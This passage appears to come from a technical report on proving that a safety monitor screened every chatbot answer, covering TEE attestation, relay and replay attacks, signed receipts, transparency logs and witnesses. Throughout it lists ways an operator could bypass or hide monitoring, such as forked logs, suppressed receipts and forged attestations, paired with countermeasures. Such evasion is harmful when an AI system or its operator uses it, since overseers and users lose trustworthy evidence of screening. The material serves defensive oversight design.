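An operator or a thief can also reuse the attestation behind a receipt. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the security firm found this weakness in Meta's system before launch. The attestations contained no timestamp and no random value from the user's phone, so somebody who broke into a TEE once could have saved its attestation and connection keys and used them indefinitely to run a fake server anywhere in the world. The same flaw would undo much of the benefit of changing a monitor's signing key every hour, because a thief with one hour's key could keep presenting that hour's attestation.

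Meta responded by adding a random value that the phone sends when it opens an encrypted connection. This stops replays, but a server can still borrow a new attestation from another machine, an attack known as a *relay*.

Suppose the man's software tries to connect to the wrapper and asks for an attestation containing its nonce, but the connection ends at the operator's ordinary server. That server forwards the nonce to the genuine wrapper and passes back the reply. The attestation is seconds old and has the correct nonce and measurement, but it describes the wrapper's machine, while the man's question is about to go to the ordinary server.

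*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines attackers who read a request and then forward it to the genuine service, so that the user still gets the expected result. Such a relay doesn't let the operator forge a receipt, because only the genuine monitor can sign one. But the operator can read the question and send the user an answer before the monitor has finished screening it. The user would then be relying on the monitor to screen the request before it is answered, when the monitor can't stop the answer from being sent.

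### Tying the attestation to the connection

The solution is to include in the attestation something that belongs to this connection and no other. Under TLS 1.3, the current standard for encrypted web connections, each computer generates a temporary secret and sends a public value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same encryption key. TLSLatch, the system that Gu and colleagues built, has the protected machine attest a hash of its public value Y:

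b = H(role, group, Y)

"Role" marks the value as the server's, and "group" identifies the type of calculation. The user's software computes b from the Y it received and holds back the question until an attestation arrives with the same b. If the ordinary server sends its own Y, the hashes differ. If it forwards the wrapper's Y, the hashes match, but the server can't decrypt the question because it doesn't have the wrapper's temporary secret. Even somebody who had stolen the service's long-term certificate key couldn't read the question, as long as the temporary secret stayed in the TEE.

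An attestation can still be relayed if it covers the wrong value. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, analysed seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection while the two computers are still setting it up. The attested values included a nonce from the user, the server's public key, and both together. Using ProVerif, a program that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks, they proved that all seven allow relay attacks. The attacker needs the private key that the protected program uses for connections, but may be able to get it without physical access. The researchers say Meta's system was still vulnerable in September 2026.

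Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting after the connection is open and including a secret that only its two ends share. TLSLatch's method isn't one of the seven, but its hash also lacks a shared secret, so it doesn't meet their criterion. Gu and colleagues' argument for its safety depends on the temporary secret never leaving the TEE. Sakurai's list of approved machines also guards against relay, assuming an attacker needs physical access to steal the necessary keys. A wrapper that handles private medical questions would do well to follow Sardar and colleagues' advice, and it can also use an approved list.

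### What the PRA-TLS analysis proved

*PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) uses another such program, Tamarin, to check a protocol against both replay and relay. Unlike a screening receipt, the protocol is meant to show a remote verifier that an ordinary program calling a TEE on the same machine is genuine, as well as the TEE itself. A trusted background program, the daemon, measures the calling program and produces the evidence. In the relay attack the paper covers, a malicious program forwards the verifier's nonce to a second, honest machine and presents that machine's evidence as its own.

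To prevent this, the daemon uses its own small TEE program. This program and the TEE that the ordinary program called each derive a secret key from the processor they run on. The daemon's TEE program encrypts the nonce with its key, and the other TEE checks the result. If the two were on different machines, their keys would differ and the check would fail.

Tamarin considered any number of simultaneous sessions and an attacker who can read, block, change and resend messages but can't break the cryptography. It confirmed these properties of the model:

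- The verifier accepts evidence only if it issued the nonce in that evidence earlier.
- The verifier never accepts evidence twice for the same nonce.
- The daemon generated any accepted evidence beforehand, with the same values.
- Before the verifier accepts any evidence, both TEE programs have derived the same key for that nonce, and the one that the ordinary program called has completed its check.

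It also confirmed that the steps happen in the intended order and that the attacker never learns the shared key.

The model replaces TLS with a perfectly secure channel, so the proof doesn't show that tying an attestation to a connection works. The attacks that Sardar and colleagues found are in the part the model leaves out. PRA-TLS resists relay because of the shared key, but the same key implies the same machine only if the processor derives keys as its maker promises. Sasaki and colleagues also left out the attestation of the TEE itself, citing earlier studies. They assumed that the operating system's kernel and the daemon are trustworthy, but an operator who controls the machine could violate that assumption.

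The two replay properties apply more directly to screening receipts. The man's software should accept only nonces it issued, and accept each one only once. If it sent the same nonce with two identical questions, the operator could answer both with one receipt.

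## Checking a receipt, step by step

The user who asked about painkillers has an answer on her screen, and her software has the receipt that came with it. To check the receipt, the software needs the exact question and answer, the nonce it sent, the wrapper's attestation, the hardware vendor's root certificate and revocation data, and the regulator's list of approved releases. An entry in that list might look like this:

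```
{
  "release":       "dose-monitor 2.3",
  "measurement":   "a7f0…3c9d",
  "monitor_hash":  "91c4…0ae8",
  "policy_hash":   "2d58…e6b1",
  "approved_from": "2026-11-15",
  "withdrawn":     null
}
```

### The procedure

1. Obtain the attestation. The software downloads it from the wrapper and traces its signature back to the vendor's root certificate. It rejects a machine that is in debug mode or has outdated or revoked security software.
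2. Compare the measurement with a reviewed build. The attestation reports `a7f0…3c9d`, and the software looks for that value among the regulator's current entries.
3. Match the key. The software takes the wrapper's public key from the attestation and ignores any copy it finds elsewhere.
4. Verify the signature. The software removes the `signature` field, puts the remaining fields into canonical form, and checks `5be2…d04f` against the attested key. It then confirms that `attestation_hash` is the hash of the document from step 1 and that `measurement` is the value from step 2.
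5. Recompute both hashes. The saved question must give `4f9a…c21e` and the saved answer `b06d…77f3`.
6. Check freshness. The nonce must be `e3b7…50d2`, the value the software sent with this question, and the software must not have accepted another receipt for it.
7. Read the verdict. The software confirms that `monitor_hash` and `policy_hash` belong to the same list entry as the measurement, and then reads "allowed". If the verdict is "blocked" and she received the answer anyway, she has signed evidence for a complaint.

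The software can do the first three steps before it sends the question, and needs to repeat them only when the wrapper changes its key. It needs to do the other four for every receipt. An auditor checking a receipt months later uses `attestation_hash` to retrieve the attestation from an archive, and needs a log's timestamp in place of step 6.

Step 3 matters even for formats that include the signer's public key in each receipt. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft format, states that the embedded key is not enough and requires checkers to get a trusted copy separately.

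Tsyrulnikov forbids a checker to interpret anything in a receipt until the signature has passed, which limits the harm a forged receipt can do to the checking software. His binary format allows this because the signature covers the contents as a plain string of bytes. With the JSON example, the software can't fully follow this rule because it has to parse the receipt to remove the signature.

A program could also skip the first three steps and still show a green tick. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires every checker to state which of two results it reached. The weaker result means the receipt is well formed and somebody's key signed it. Only the stronger, which includes checking the attestation, the key and the measurement, counts as evidence that a TEE produced the receipt.

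### Where the expected measurement comes from

The regulator has to link `a7f0…3c9d` to code that somebody has read. The operator publishes the wrapper's source code, and the regulator's reviewers read it, compile it and calculate the compiled code's measurement.

This requires a *reproducible build*, meaning the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Ordinary builds often include details such as the date, which change the hash. With a reproducible build, a university or a competitor can repeat the regulator's calculation and object if the result differs.

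The open-source system dstack, from the company Phala Network, shows how this works on Intel's hardware. zkSecurity, a firm that audited parts of dstack in 2025, describes registers that software can add to but not reset. Each time the machine loads a component, it updates a register in the same way that AEX extends its hash chain:

new value = Hash(old value, hash of the component)

The registers cover the firmware, the operating system and a configuration file that lists the applications. A dstack tool repeats the calculation on any computer, so a regulator can work out the expected values without buying a server with Intel's protection.

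A reproducible build also reproduces any faults in the program. In its audit, zkSecurity found that dstack's production system still contained qemu-guest-agent, a program normally used to manage a virtual machine from its host. A matching measurement would not have revealed this problem. Phala addressed the audit's findings in a later release.

Reviewers also have to check how the configuration file names its applications. If it identifies an application by a label such as "latest", the operator can assign that label to new software without changing the file or its hash. Naming each application by its own hash prevents this. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests confidential AI services daily, reported in May 2026 that most gateways built on dstack used changeable labels.

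Every update needs a new entry in the list. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators of confidential AI systems to record new measurements whenever they update the protected machine's software, approve the change, and keep the old values in case they need to restore the previous version. If the medicines company installed an urgent security fix before the regulator approved it, every receipt would fail step 2. The regulator also has to keep old entries with their dates, since an auditor in June may need to know which release was approved in March.

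The operator shouldn't keep this list itself. Some projects keep theirs on a public blockchain. *Verifying TEE Applications*, a guide to dstack, describes a contract that records the approved measurements of dstack's key-management programs, and Lit Protocol uses a similar contract for approved operating systems. Anyone can see changes to such a list, but whoever controls the contract still decides what goes on it.

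### Phala's receipts

Phala already runs a service whose customers can check receipts in much the same way. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes a program that runs in an Intel TEE and forwards questions to AI models hosted by several companies. The gateway checks the evidence for the receiving machine before it forwards a question, and signs a receipt afterwards.

These receipts cover routing and inference but contain no safety verdict. Phala's *Receipt* lists seven kinds of event that the gateway can record. Five are hashes of the request or response at different points, one is the chosen route, and one is the result of checking the model's host. A "verified" result therefore concerns the host, so an answer recommending eighty tablets instead of eight would still get the same kind of receipt.

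Phala describes five checks for its customers' software:

- It verifies a fresh attestation of the gateway, including the gateway's list of keys, their expiry date and the measured configuration.
- Before sending the question, it confirms that the connection uses a key from that list.
- It downloads the receipt and verifies its signature with another key from the list.
- It compares the two hashes with the exact bytes it sent and received.
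- It confirms that the gateway checked the model's host, then downloads the evidence for that host and examines it.

The last check is necessary because the receipt alone contains only the gateway's claims about the host. The evidence for these claims differs between hosts. Phala's *TCB and Claims* explains that the gateway marks each claim as asserted, refuted or unknown, and records whether it rests on hardware evidence or a company's statement. Phala advises customers to treat "unknown" as not proven. Software that rejected only refuted claims would accept a host that had supplied no evidence.

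### Why an ordinary client checks nothing

A customer can send a question to Phala's gateway with curl, a standard program for making web requests, and get a normal answer. Curl confirms that it has reached the right web address, as a browser does, but doesn't verify the attestation, the attested connection key or the receipt. The gateway doesn't forward a question if its check of the host fails. This protects a customer using curl only if the program at that address is the gateway, which curl doesn't verify.

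The customer can also download the attestation and the receipt with curl, but that doesn't verify them. Code on a web page can check them, but Phala points out that such code can't see which key the server is using, so it can't tie the connection to the attestation. Someone using a chatbot in a browser would need separate software to do that.

Even Phala's own library for developers checks a receipt only when the application triggers the check. By default, it keeps the latest 32 requests that have receipts, and only until the program closes. A separate Phala program, Private AI Proxy, checks every receipt automatically, but only after it has delivered the answer.

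A "verified" badge in the operator's own app would again give the user only the operator's word. Cohere, an AI company, lets customers verify its confidential deployments. It tells them to use the app's display for review, but to base decisions about trust on a check run by their own software.

### Why a pass needs an independent list

A customer whose software completes all five checks knows that a genuine TEE running some release of the gateway handled the exchange. According to Phala, the checks identify a reviewed release only if the software also enforces a list of approved configurations from an independent source.

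Suppose Phala, or somebody who had taken over its systems, installed an altered gateway that copied every question to another server. The hardware would correctly attest the altered gateway, the gateway's key would be in the attestation, and both hashes would match. If the customer's software had got the expected configuration hash from the gateway, it would be comparing the altered gateway with itself. Phala warns customers never to get the expected hash this way.

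Phala publishes the configuration hash of every production release and the file anyone can use to recompute it. It normally publishes them at least three days before the release goes live, or later if the change is urgent. Outside reviewers can examine what Phala publishes, but Phala still writes the list of hashes. A regulator copying this arrangement for the medicines chatbot would probably want more than three days to review a new wrapper.

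Phala's library also doesn't check whether the gateway runs the production or the development version of its operating system, so customers need a second tool for that. In May 2026, the month before Phala announced the gateway, *Is private inference real yet?* reported on models labelled as Phala's on RedPill, another AI gateway. Their attestations were genuine, but the models all ran on development systems that let the operator log in remotely.

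The registry also found that one of Phala's verification programs read statements from Intel's and NVIDIA's attestation services without checking their signatures, and acknowledged that its own tests inherited this fault. On 5 May, a stricter program compared the model name in the evidence with the one it had requested from the provider NEAR AI, and found that a Qwen model had replaced the requested DeepSeek model.

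### Failures in practice

NanoGPT, which resells access to many AI models, passes on receipts from RedPill in the same format as Phala's. Its documentation describes several ways an honest exchange can fail the check.

If the connection breaks while the answer is arriving, there is usually no receipt, even if the service has already sent a receipt number. Any receipt that exists covers the complete answer, so it doesn't match the part that arrived.

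Receipts also disappear, and in NanoGPT's tests they were gone within a day. A user who became ill two days after following the medicines chatbot's advice would be too late to get one. The chatbot's operator should therefore send the receipt with the answer, and the user's software should immediately save it along with the attestation and both texts.

NanoGPT causes some mismatches. It normally rebuilds non-streamed answers, so their bytes differ from the ones RedPill signed. Customers can request the original bytes for most models, but NanoGPT always rewrites one model's answers, so those never match. NanoGPT also adapts every request before forwarding it, so the request hash covers NanoGPT's version, and the customer has to trust NanoGPT about what it changed.

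Some of the confidential models that NanoGPT offers come from hosts that don't sign receipts. For others, even a valid receipt has little evidence behind it. When RedPill sends a question to the host Tinfoil, RedPill's record contains no hardware evidence. For NEAR AI, the record covers only NEAR's gateway, not the machine that runs the model.

NanoGPT publishes a sample program for checking receipts, but warns that the program doesn't verify the attestation's signature. A customer who used it unchanged could accept an attestation that the operator had made up.

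Strict checking can also interrupt a service. On 19 November 2026, NanoGPT listed eight confidential models and variants that it was withholding because their measurements had not yet been independently verified. Requests for them returned an error. If a medicines chatbot enforced the regulator's list, its operator would have to accept similar interruptions or get each release approved before installing it.

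### What to do with each result

Honest exchanges can fail in many ways, so a user can't tell what to do next from software that reports only "valid" or "invalid". Guan proposes eight results for AEX, which separate cases such as a broken connection and an altered answer. A screening receipt can use a shorter set.

| Result | Innocent explanation | Suspicious explanation | What the checker should do |
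|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The monitor screened the exchange | The operator forged the attestation with a key taken from its own hardware | Save the receipt, the attestation and both texts |
| Mismatch in a text | A server reformatted the text, or the user copied only part of it | The operator changed the answer after screening, or sent a receipt for another exchange | Recompute the hash from the saved bytes, and report the exchange if it still differs |
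| Mismatch in the measurement | The operator installed an update early, or the software has an old copy of the list | The operator is running a modified wrapper | Download the current list, and reject the receipt unless the value is on it |
| Truncated | The connection dropped | The operator cut the connection to avoid supplying a receipt | Treat the partial answer as unscreened, and ask again with a new nonce |
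| Key unavailable | The wrapper has a new key, or the attestation archive is offline | The operator signed with a key that no TEE holds | Save the receipt as unverified, and look for the attestation again later |
| No receipt | The receipt expired, or the software failed to save it | The operator bypassed the monitor | Request the receipt at once, and record a possible omission if none arrives |

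If a text doesn't match its hash in the receipt, the signature helps narrow down the cause. If the signature is valid, the wrapper signed hashes of a different text, and the checker has to find where the two versions diverged. If it is invalid, someone may have altered the receipt, or it may have been damaged in transit, so the checker should download another copy before comparing texts.

The software should limit how often it looks for a missing key. Otherwise, Guan notes, an attacker could send receipts with invented key identifiers to trigger endless downloads.

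A truncated answer is the easiest failure for a dishonest operator to disguise. Suppose the chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day and one connection in 200 drops. The operator could hide 50 answers that it cut short to avoid screening them among the 500 accidental truncations. A single user can't tell whether a truncation was deliberate, but somebody who collected many reports could check whether truncations were more common when people asked about doses, which shouldn't happen with ordinary network faults.

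Asking again doesn't resolve the first failure either. If the operator skipped the monitor the first time and used it the second time, the user gets a valid receipt for the second answer only. Her software should therefore keep its record of the failed exchange even after the retry succeeds.

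## Detecting requests that never got a receipt

No number of valid receipts can show that the monitor screened everything. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a general version of this by comparing two possible histories. In one, the medicines chatbot answers ten questions and the monitor screens them all. In the other, it answers eleven, and the operator bypasses the monitor for the eleventh. The claim that the monitor screened everything is true only in the first history, but the operator gives an auditor the same ten receipts in both, so the auditor can't confirm the claim by examining them. Signing the receipts, chaining them together and depositing copies with an outsider doesn't help, because the signatures, chain and copies are the same whether or not the operator left out an exchange.

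The claim that every request was screened is much easier to refute than to confirm. One authenticated answer that bypassed the monitor refutes it. To confirm it, the auditor needs a record that the operator didn't write and that would show any unscreened answer.

### A rule that every answer carries a receipt

Users' own copies of their exchanges are the most obvious record of this kind, but users can learn little from a missing receipt if the operator issues receipts only sometimes. If the regulator requires a receipt with every answer, the woman who asked about painkillers can find an omission without access to the operator's machines. Her software can detect that an answer came without a receipt and, after ruling out a dropped connection, report a breach.

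Guan's AEX format has a setting for this purpose. The user's software adds a few values to its request, for example:

```
"attestation": { "nonce": "e3b7…50d2", "required": true }
```

Guan's `required` flag guards against a silent downgrade, in which a service that normally signs its answers returns an unsigned one and the user doesn't notice. The flag requires the service to return an error instead, so an honest operator's users find out immediately if its signing system breaks down.

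A dishonest operator can ignore the flag, and a server between the user and the service could delete it. The user's software therefore has to record that it requested a receipt and reject any answer that arrives without one. It shouldn't rely on Guan's list of results, because one result covers both a response with no signed record and a response to which AEX doesn't apply, and only the first could mean that a screening receipt was omitted.

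The operator can also see from the flag who is checking for receipts. It could then screen only the flagged requests, and everyone who looked for a receipt would still find a valid one. This evasion fails if popular apps send the flag by default, whether or not their users look at the result.

### People who will not report an omission

Some users don't want screening, so they won't complain about a missing receipt. One example is a person who asks the chatbot how many tablets would kill someone without arousing suspicion. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers had no reason to complain either. The strangers did, but they hadn't made the requests and had no record of them. Because Grok posted many of the images publicly, a rule that every posted image must link to its receipt would have let anyone check whether the request had been screened. The rule would not have covered images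 that users made in Grok's separate app and kept to themselves.

Favoured customers may not want screening. A monitor blocks some harmless answers, and a large customer that finds this annoying might negotiate unscreened access. The customer then gets fewer refusals and the operator keeps the contract, so neither has much reason to report the arrangement.

The operator's own use of the chatbot may be the hardest to see from outside. Employees query it, automated tests send it thousands of questions, and contractors rate its answers. This internal use included the contractor exchanges that Anthropic's classifiers missed.

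These are also the exchanges where screening matters most to everyone else. If all ordinary users of the medicines chatbot checked their receipts, they could confirm that the monitor screens people who ask ordinary questions, but a regulator worried about poisoners would learn very little.

### Recording each request before screening it

Kamimura's refusal-events draft, now in its fourth revision (October 2026), approaches omissions through bookkeeping. The AI system records an event called ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It later records one outcome, which is DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced an answer, or ERROR if it failed. Each outcome names the ATTEMPT it belongs to. In a complete record, therefore,

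|ATTEMPT| = |DENY| + |GENERATE| + |ERROR|

where the bars mean "the number of". The order of events matters. If the system made its first record only after the safety check, an operator could look at the result and then decide whether the request had ever existed.

Suppose the medicines chatbot receives ten requests. It answers six, refuses three and fails on one, so 10 = 6 + 3 + 1. In request 7, a user asks what dose would be lethal and the chatbot answers. The operator wants to hide this.

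| What the operator does | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Does the equation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Deletes the outcome of request 7 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Deletes that outcome and records a second one for request 5 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Deletes both records of request 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Yes |
| Never records request 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Yes |

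An auditor who checked only the totals would miss the duplicate outcome for request 5. The draft's full rule catches it by requiring exactly one outcome for every ATTEMPT. Matching attempts to outcomes cannot reveal the last two cases, because nine complete pairs look the same as an accurate record of nine requests.

Kamimura acknowledges both gaps. Detecting a deleted pair requires an outside commitment to the full set of records, such as a public log. An AI system that bypasses logging "cannot be detected by this mechanism alone." In earlier versions of the draft, Kamimura wrote that recording ATTEMPT first "prevents" selective logging. Kamimura removed that word in the October revision and now claims only that anyone who checks will be able to see an ATTEMPT without an outcome.

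The only known implementation is still a proof of concept from Kamimura's own organisation. Nobody has assessed it against the draft, and no regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in this format.

The idea would still improve a screening system. A wrapper in a TEE could sign an ATTEMPT when it receives the question and a receipt when the monitor finishes. If the monitor ran alongside the service and returned "blocked", but the operator sent the answer anyway, the operator would have a reason to discard the receipt. An ATTEMPT already registered elsewhere would then have no matching outcome.

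### How a transparency log works

Kamimura's draft relies on a transparency log to hold its records. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, describes the general framework for such logs that the draft builds on. The IETF published it as a proposed standard in June 2026.

Most transparency logs arrange their entries in a *Merkle tree*, a structure that condenses any number of entries into a single hash. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. For four receipts with hashes h1 to h4, the root is

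```
root_4 = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
```

To show the user that her receipt is the third entry, the log sends her an *inclusion proof* consisting of h4 and H(h1, h2). Her software hashes her own receipt to get h3, computes the root from these values, and compares it with the root the log has published. The proof stays short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. In a log of 100,000 receipts, a proof contains at most 17 hashes.

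The log also has to show that it never changes or deletes old entries. When two more receipts arrive, the new root is

```
root_6 = H( root_4, H(h5, h6) )
```

Anyone who saved root_4 can ask for H(h5, h6), repeat this calculation, and confirm that the new tree still contains the old one. This check, called a *consistency proof*, would fail if the log had since removed the second receipt, because root_4 and H(h5, h6) would no longer hash to the new root.

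Once both records of request 7 are in the log, the operator can't delete them without breaking later consistency proofs. How much this helps depends on how quickly records enter the log. Kamimura suggests registering events once a day for basic deployments, which would give the operator up to a day to decide which pairs of records to leave out. For the most demanding deployments, he suggests registering events within seconds.

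The log can't reveal an exchange that nobody submitted. Tsyrulnikov says this of his own receipts, and lists policies an operator would need besides a log: compulsory submission, counters that only go up, a signed list of the receipts in each session, or user software that requires an inclusion proof, which shows that a receipt is in the log. The last is the easiest to enforce from outside. If the woman's software rejects any answer whose receipt lacks this proof, the operator can't give her a receipt and hide it from the regulator. However, this check delays the answer until the log has responded. Publishing records also reduces privacy, even when the log holds only hashes.

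### Different histories for different people

A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, showing the user one that includes the records of request 7 and the auditor another that omits them. Each tree would pass every proof. In tests of *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, each branch of a forked log was valid by itself, so checking a single log could not reveal the fork. When the system also recorded the roots on a blockchain, outside the log operator's control, comparison with those roots exposed all ten test forks.

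*Witnesses* make this comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that receives the log's latest root and size, called a checkpoint, and signs it only after verifying that the new tree extends the one it signed before. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but detecting two versions of history takes several. A message on the mailing list for Sigsum, a transparency log, adds that a witness's signature shows only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to that witness. A witness's first signature shows even less, because the witness has no earlier tree to compare against.

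Users' software can therefore require signatures from a minimum number of witnesses, as *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, recommends before trusting an inclusion proof. Suppose there are M witnesses and the software requires N signatures. Two conflicting trees with N signatures each must share at least

2N − M

witnesses, and every one of those must have broken the rules by signing both. If the software requires three signatures out of five, a single dishonest witness could be enough to support both trees. If it requires four out of five, the log needs three.

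This calculation assumes that the user and the auditor rely on the same five witnesses. According to another message on the Sigsum mailing list, if the user's software trusts one group of witnesses and the auditor trusts a completely separate one, the log can show each group a different tree without anyone noticing. The regulator should therefore publish one list of witnesses for everybody.

Witnesses don't read the log's entries, so they would sign a log full of invented receipts. Somebody else still has to examine the contents. Witnesses also need to be independent of each other. A transparency.dev post reports that custodians around the world hold 15 witness devices, but one team, TrustFabric, is responsible for the whole network. The post lists adding more independent organisations as a goal.

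Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026), a draft for recording what AI agents do, requires the log's operator to have no financial or operational interest in the agent. Emirdag warns that if the company and the log's operator collude, they can suppress evidence without being detected by anyone who relies only on that log. A medicines company that ran its own log without witnesses could do this without colluding with anyone. Some current systems also lack witnesses, including the one in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which presents signed receipts for AI policy decisions. The paper describes its design as a local evidence mechanism with no public log.

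### Receipts that exist but stay hidden

An operator may also hide receipts that the monitor did sign, for example because they are marked "blocked". Under Emirdag's rules, each record carries the next number in a sequence, and a gap counts as a failed check. But the operator numbers its own records, so it could number only the ones it wants to keep. If a monitor in a TEE assigned the numbers instead, a hidden receipt would leave a gap that the operator couldn't close.

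An operator can hide the most recent receipts without leaving a gap in the sequence. Suppose the monitor signs 5,000 receipts, and the operator publishes only the first 4,800 and restarts the monitor. Linking the receipts in a hash chain doesn't prevent this, because any opening part of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so the shortened log looks complete. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, describes the same problem with its own log. Someone other than the operator can catch the omission by keeping the latest hash and the number of entries. *CPP Core* (2026), a draft from the same family as Kamimura's, now requires checkers to compare the size of the log's tree with a sealed count of events.

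*Notarized Agents* offers another way to supply that count. Its receipts come from the outside services that an AI agent calls, so an agent that acts without calling any of them leaves no receipts, and its owner can't tell it apart from an agent that did nothing. The paper calls this the suppression attack and proposes that some services send regular signed messages, or heartbeats, even when nothing has happened. A missing heartbeat would be evidence of suppression. The operator could block the heartbeats too, so the paper suggests sending some directly to the owner. It presents the idea as a sketch for future work.

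For the medicines chatbot, the monitor could send the log a signed total every minute, such as "4,912 receipts so far". The operator could then hide at most the receipts issued in the last minute before a restart. But these heartbeats can't show that every question reaches the monitor, because a monitor that received none would keep sending the same correct total.

An auditor also has to get the complete set of receipts out of the log. *Notarized Agents* points out that a log could return only ten matching receipts when it holds twenty, and the auditor would see no sign of the omission because all ten would pass every check. This may happen without any dishonesty, because some logs can't search by the necessary field, or the owner may have asked the wrong log. The paper suggests that the log sign a statement that its search results are complete, that the signer submit each receipt to several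 independent logs, or that the auditor download everything and search it locally.

The full download is practical for a service of moderate size, although the paper calls it expensive. A complete receipt in the paper's format takes up 467 bytes. If the medicines chatbot answers 100,000 questions a day, its receipts come to about 47 megabytes a day, or 17 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. A service with a billion answers a day would produce 467 gigabytes of receipts daily, and its auditor would need one of the other methods.

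### Comparing receipts with somebody else's record

All these measures concern records that the operator or its monitor produced. Financial auditors look for unrecorded transactions by starting from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and tracing it into the company's books. Zhao recommends doing the same for AI agents and comparing the records in both directions. An entry found only in the outside record may have been omitted from the operator's record, and an entry found only in the operator's record may have been invented.

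Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how well this works on the records that AI agents' software keeps of its own runs. They added a hash chain to one program's record, then made the program omit a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification all 28 times. They then compared records with a second ledger, which their test environment kept outside the agents' software. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It also revealed a fault that nobody had planted in SWE-agent, a widely used program, which had left rejected replies out of its records in 19 of its 28 runs in that set.

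These results are strong, but they depend on the ledger being in the researchers' test environment, which every message between the agent and its model had to pass through. A regulator has no such position inside an AI company, and the outside records it could realistically get are much less complete.

*Billing records* are probably the best of them. Customers who pay for each request receive itemised charges and have a reason to check them. If each line of the bill included a `receipt_id`, an auditor could look for charges with no receipt in the log. *Notarized Agents* suggests also making payment depend on the receipt, though it reports no adoption of its own format yet. The medicines company would then lose money on every answer it failed to screen, at least with customers who enforced the rule. A favoured customer who had asked for unscreened answers would pay anyway, but an auditor with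 access to the accounts could see the payments. Free users, subscribers on a flat monthly fee, and the company's own contractors produce no itemised bills.

The auditor must match individual entries, not just totals. If the operator skipped the monitor for 3,000 of its 100,000 daily answers, it could send 3,000 invented questions through the monitor and get a genuine receipt for each, so the totals would still agree. Zhao's proofs don't cover this case, because they assume that a company may leave actions out of its records but never adds any that didn't happen.

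*Network counts* would come from an internet provider or cloud host that measures the traffic leaving the operator's machines. The traffic is encrypted, and one connection can carry many questions. At two kilobytes each, 100,000 answers total only 200 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video, so an operator could hide thousands of unscreened answers in the ordinary variation of its traffic. Questions from its own staff might never leave the building.

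*Computing time* is harder to hide, because every answer needs some. Suppose a cloud provider confirms that the medicines company rents one H100 chip. At the 1,459 tokens a second that Wang and colleagues measured for a small language model, the chip could produce about 126 million tokens a day. Receipts for 100,000 answers of 300 tokens each would account for 30 million of those. The chip could have produced another 320,000 answers without receipts, or it could have been idle for the rest of the day. Most services keep spare capacity for busy hours, and AI developers also use their chips for training and research, so this comparison would reveal only a very large hidden service. Tsyrulnikov's receipts include the running time and peak memory of each inference, which an auditor could add up, but the signing program reports both figures itself. On a monitor's receipt, the figures would also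 cover the monitor's computing, not the chatbot's.

A discrepancy in any of these records still needs an explanation. In Zhao's hypothetical example, an email server shows four messages from an AI agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. Because people could also use that account, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth message, and the right verdict is "undecidable" until another record settles it. Logs also lose entries by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) measured a ledger that silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. An auditor who found a tenth of the medicines chatbot's receipts missing from the log should ask users for their copies before accusing anyone. If the users have valid receipts, the monitor ran and the error is in the log.

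### Answers that only the monitor can unlock

A designer could try to make unscreened answers unreadable instead of looking for omissions afterwards. The chatbot, like the monitor, would run in a TEE and would work as follows.

1. The model's developer encrypts the weights. A key server releases the decryption key only to hardware that attests an approved chatbot program.
2. That program encrypts every answer with a key that only the approved monitor holds.
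3. The monitor decrypts the answer and examines it. If the verdict is "allowed", it encrypts the answer again for the user and signs the receipt.

If the operator sent an answer without passing it through the monitor, the recipient would get ciphertext they couldn't read. This applies to the would-be poisoner, the favoured customer and the contractor, and nobody has to report anything. Zhao lists a gateway that no action can bypass among the further requirements for showing that a record is complete, and this design comes close to being such a gateway.

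This design works only if nobody can run the same model elsewhere. A medicines company that licenses its chatbot from another developer might never hold the weights in readable form. A company that trained its own model does hold them and could run a second copy without a monitor, so for that company the design mainly prevents accidents. If Anthropic's contractor platforms could have reached only a protected copy of Claude, an internal software flag could not have turned off the screening, provided the approved programs contained no such flag.

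The operator would also have to run the whole chatbot on protected GPUs, which would slow it down, instead of protecting only a small monitor. An operator that owns the machines could use the TEE.fail attacks to forge the attestation, obtain the key and decrypt the weights. It could then answer any question without the monitor, while the protected copy kept issuing valid receipts to everyone else.

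## How many spot-checks are needed

If the operator can send answers that bypass the monitor, somebody has to look for answers without valid receipts. Checkers can do this by verifying the receipts for a sample of exchanges rather than all of them. The number of spot-checks needed depends mainly on how small a gap in coverage they want to find.

### The chance of a detection

Let N be the number of answers the chatbot gives, s the share that skip the monitor, and c the probability that somebody checks any given answer. A failed check has no effect if the user ignores it or the regulator dismisses her complaint, so let r be the probability that she reports the failure and the regulator believes her.

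An answer leads to an effective detection only if the operator skipped the monitor, somebody checked the answer, and the regulator accepted the report. If these events are independent, the probability of all three is scr. The chance that none of the N answers leads to an effective detection is (1 − scr)^N, so

P(at least one effective detection) = 1 − (1 − scr)^N.

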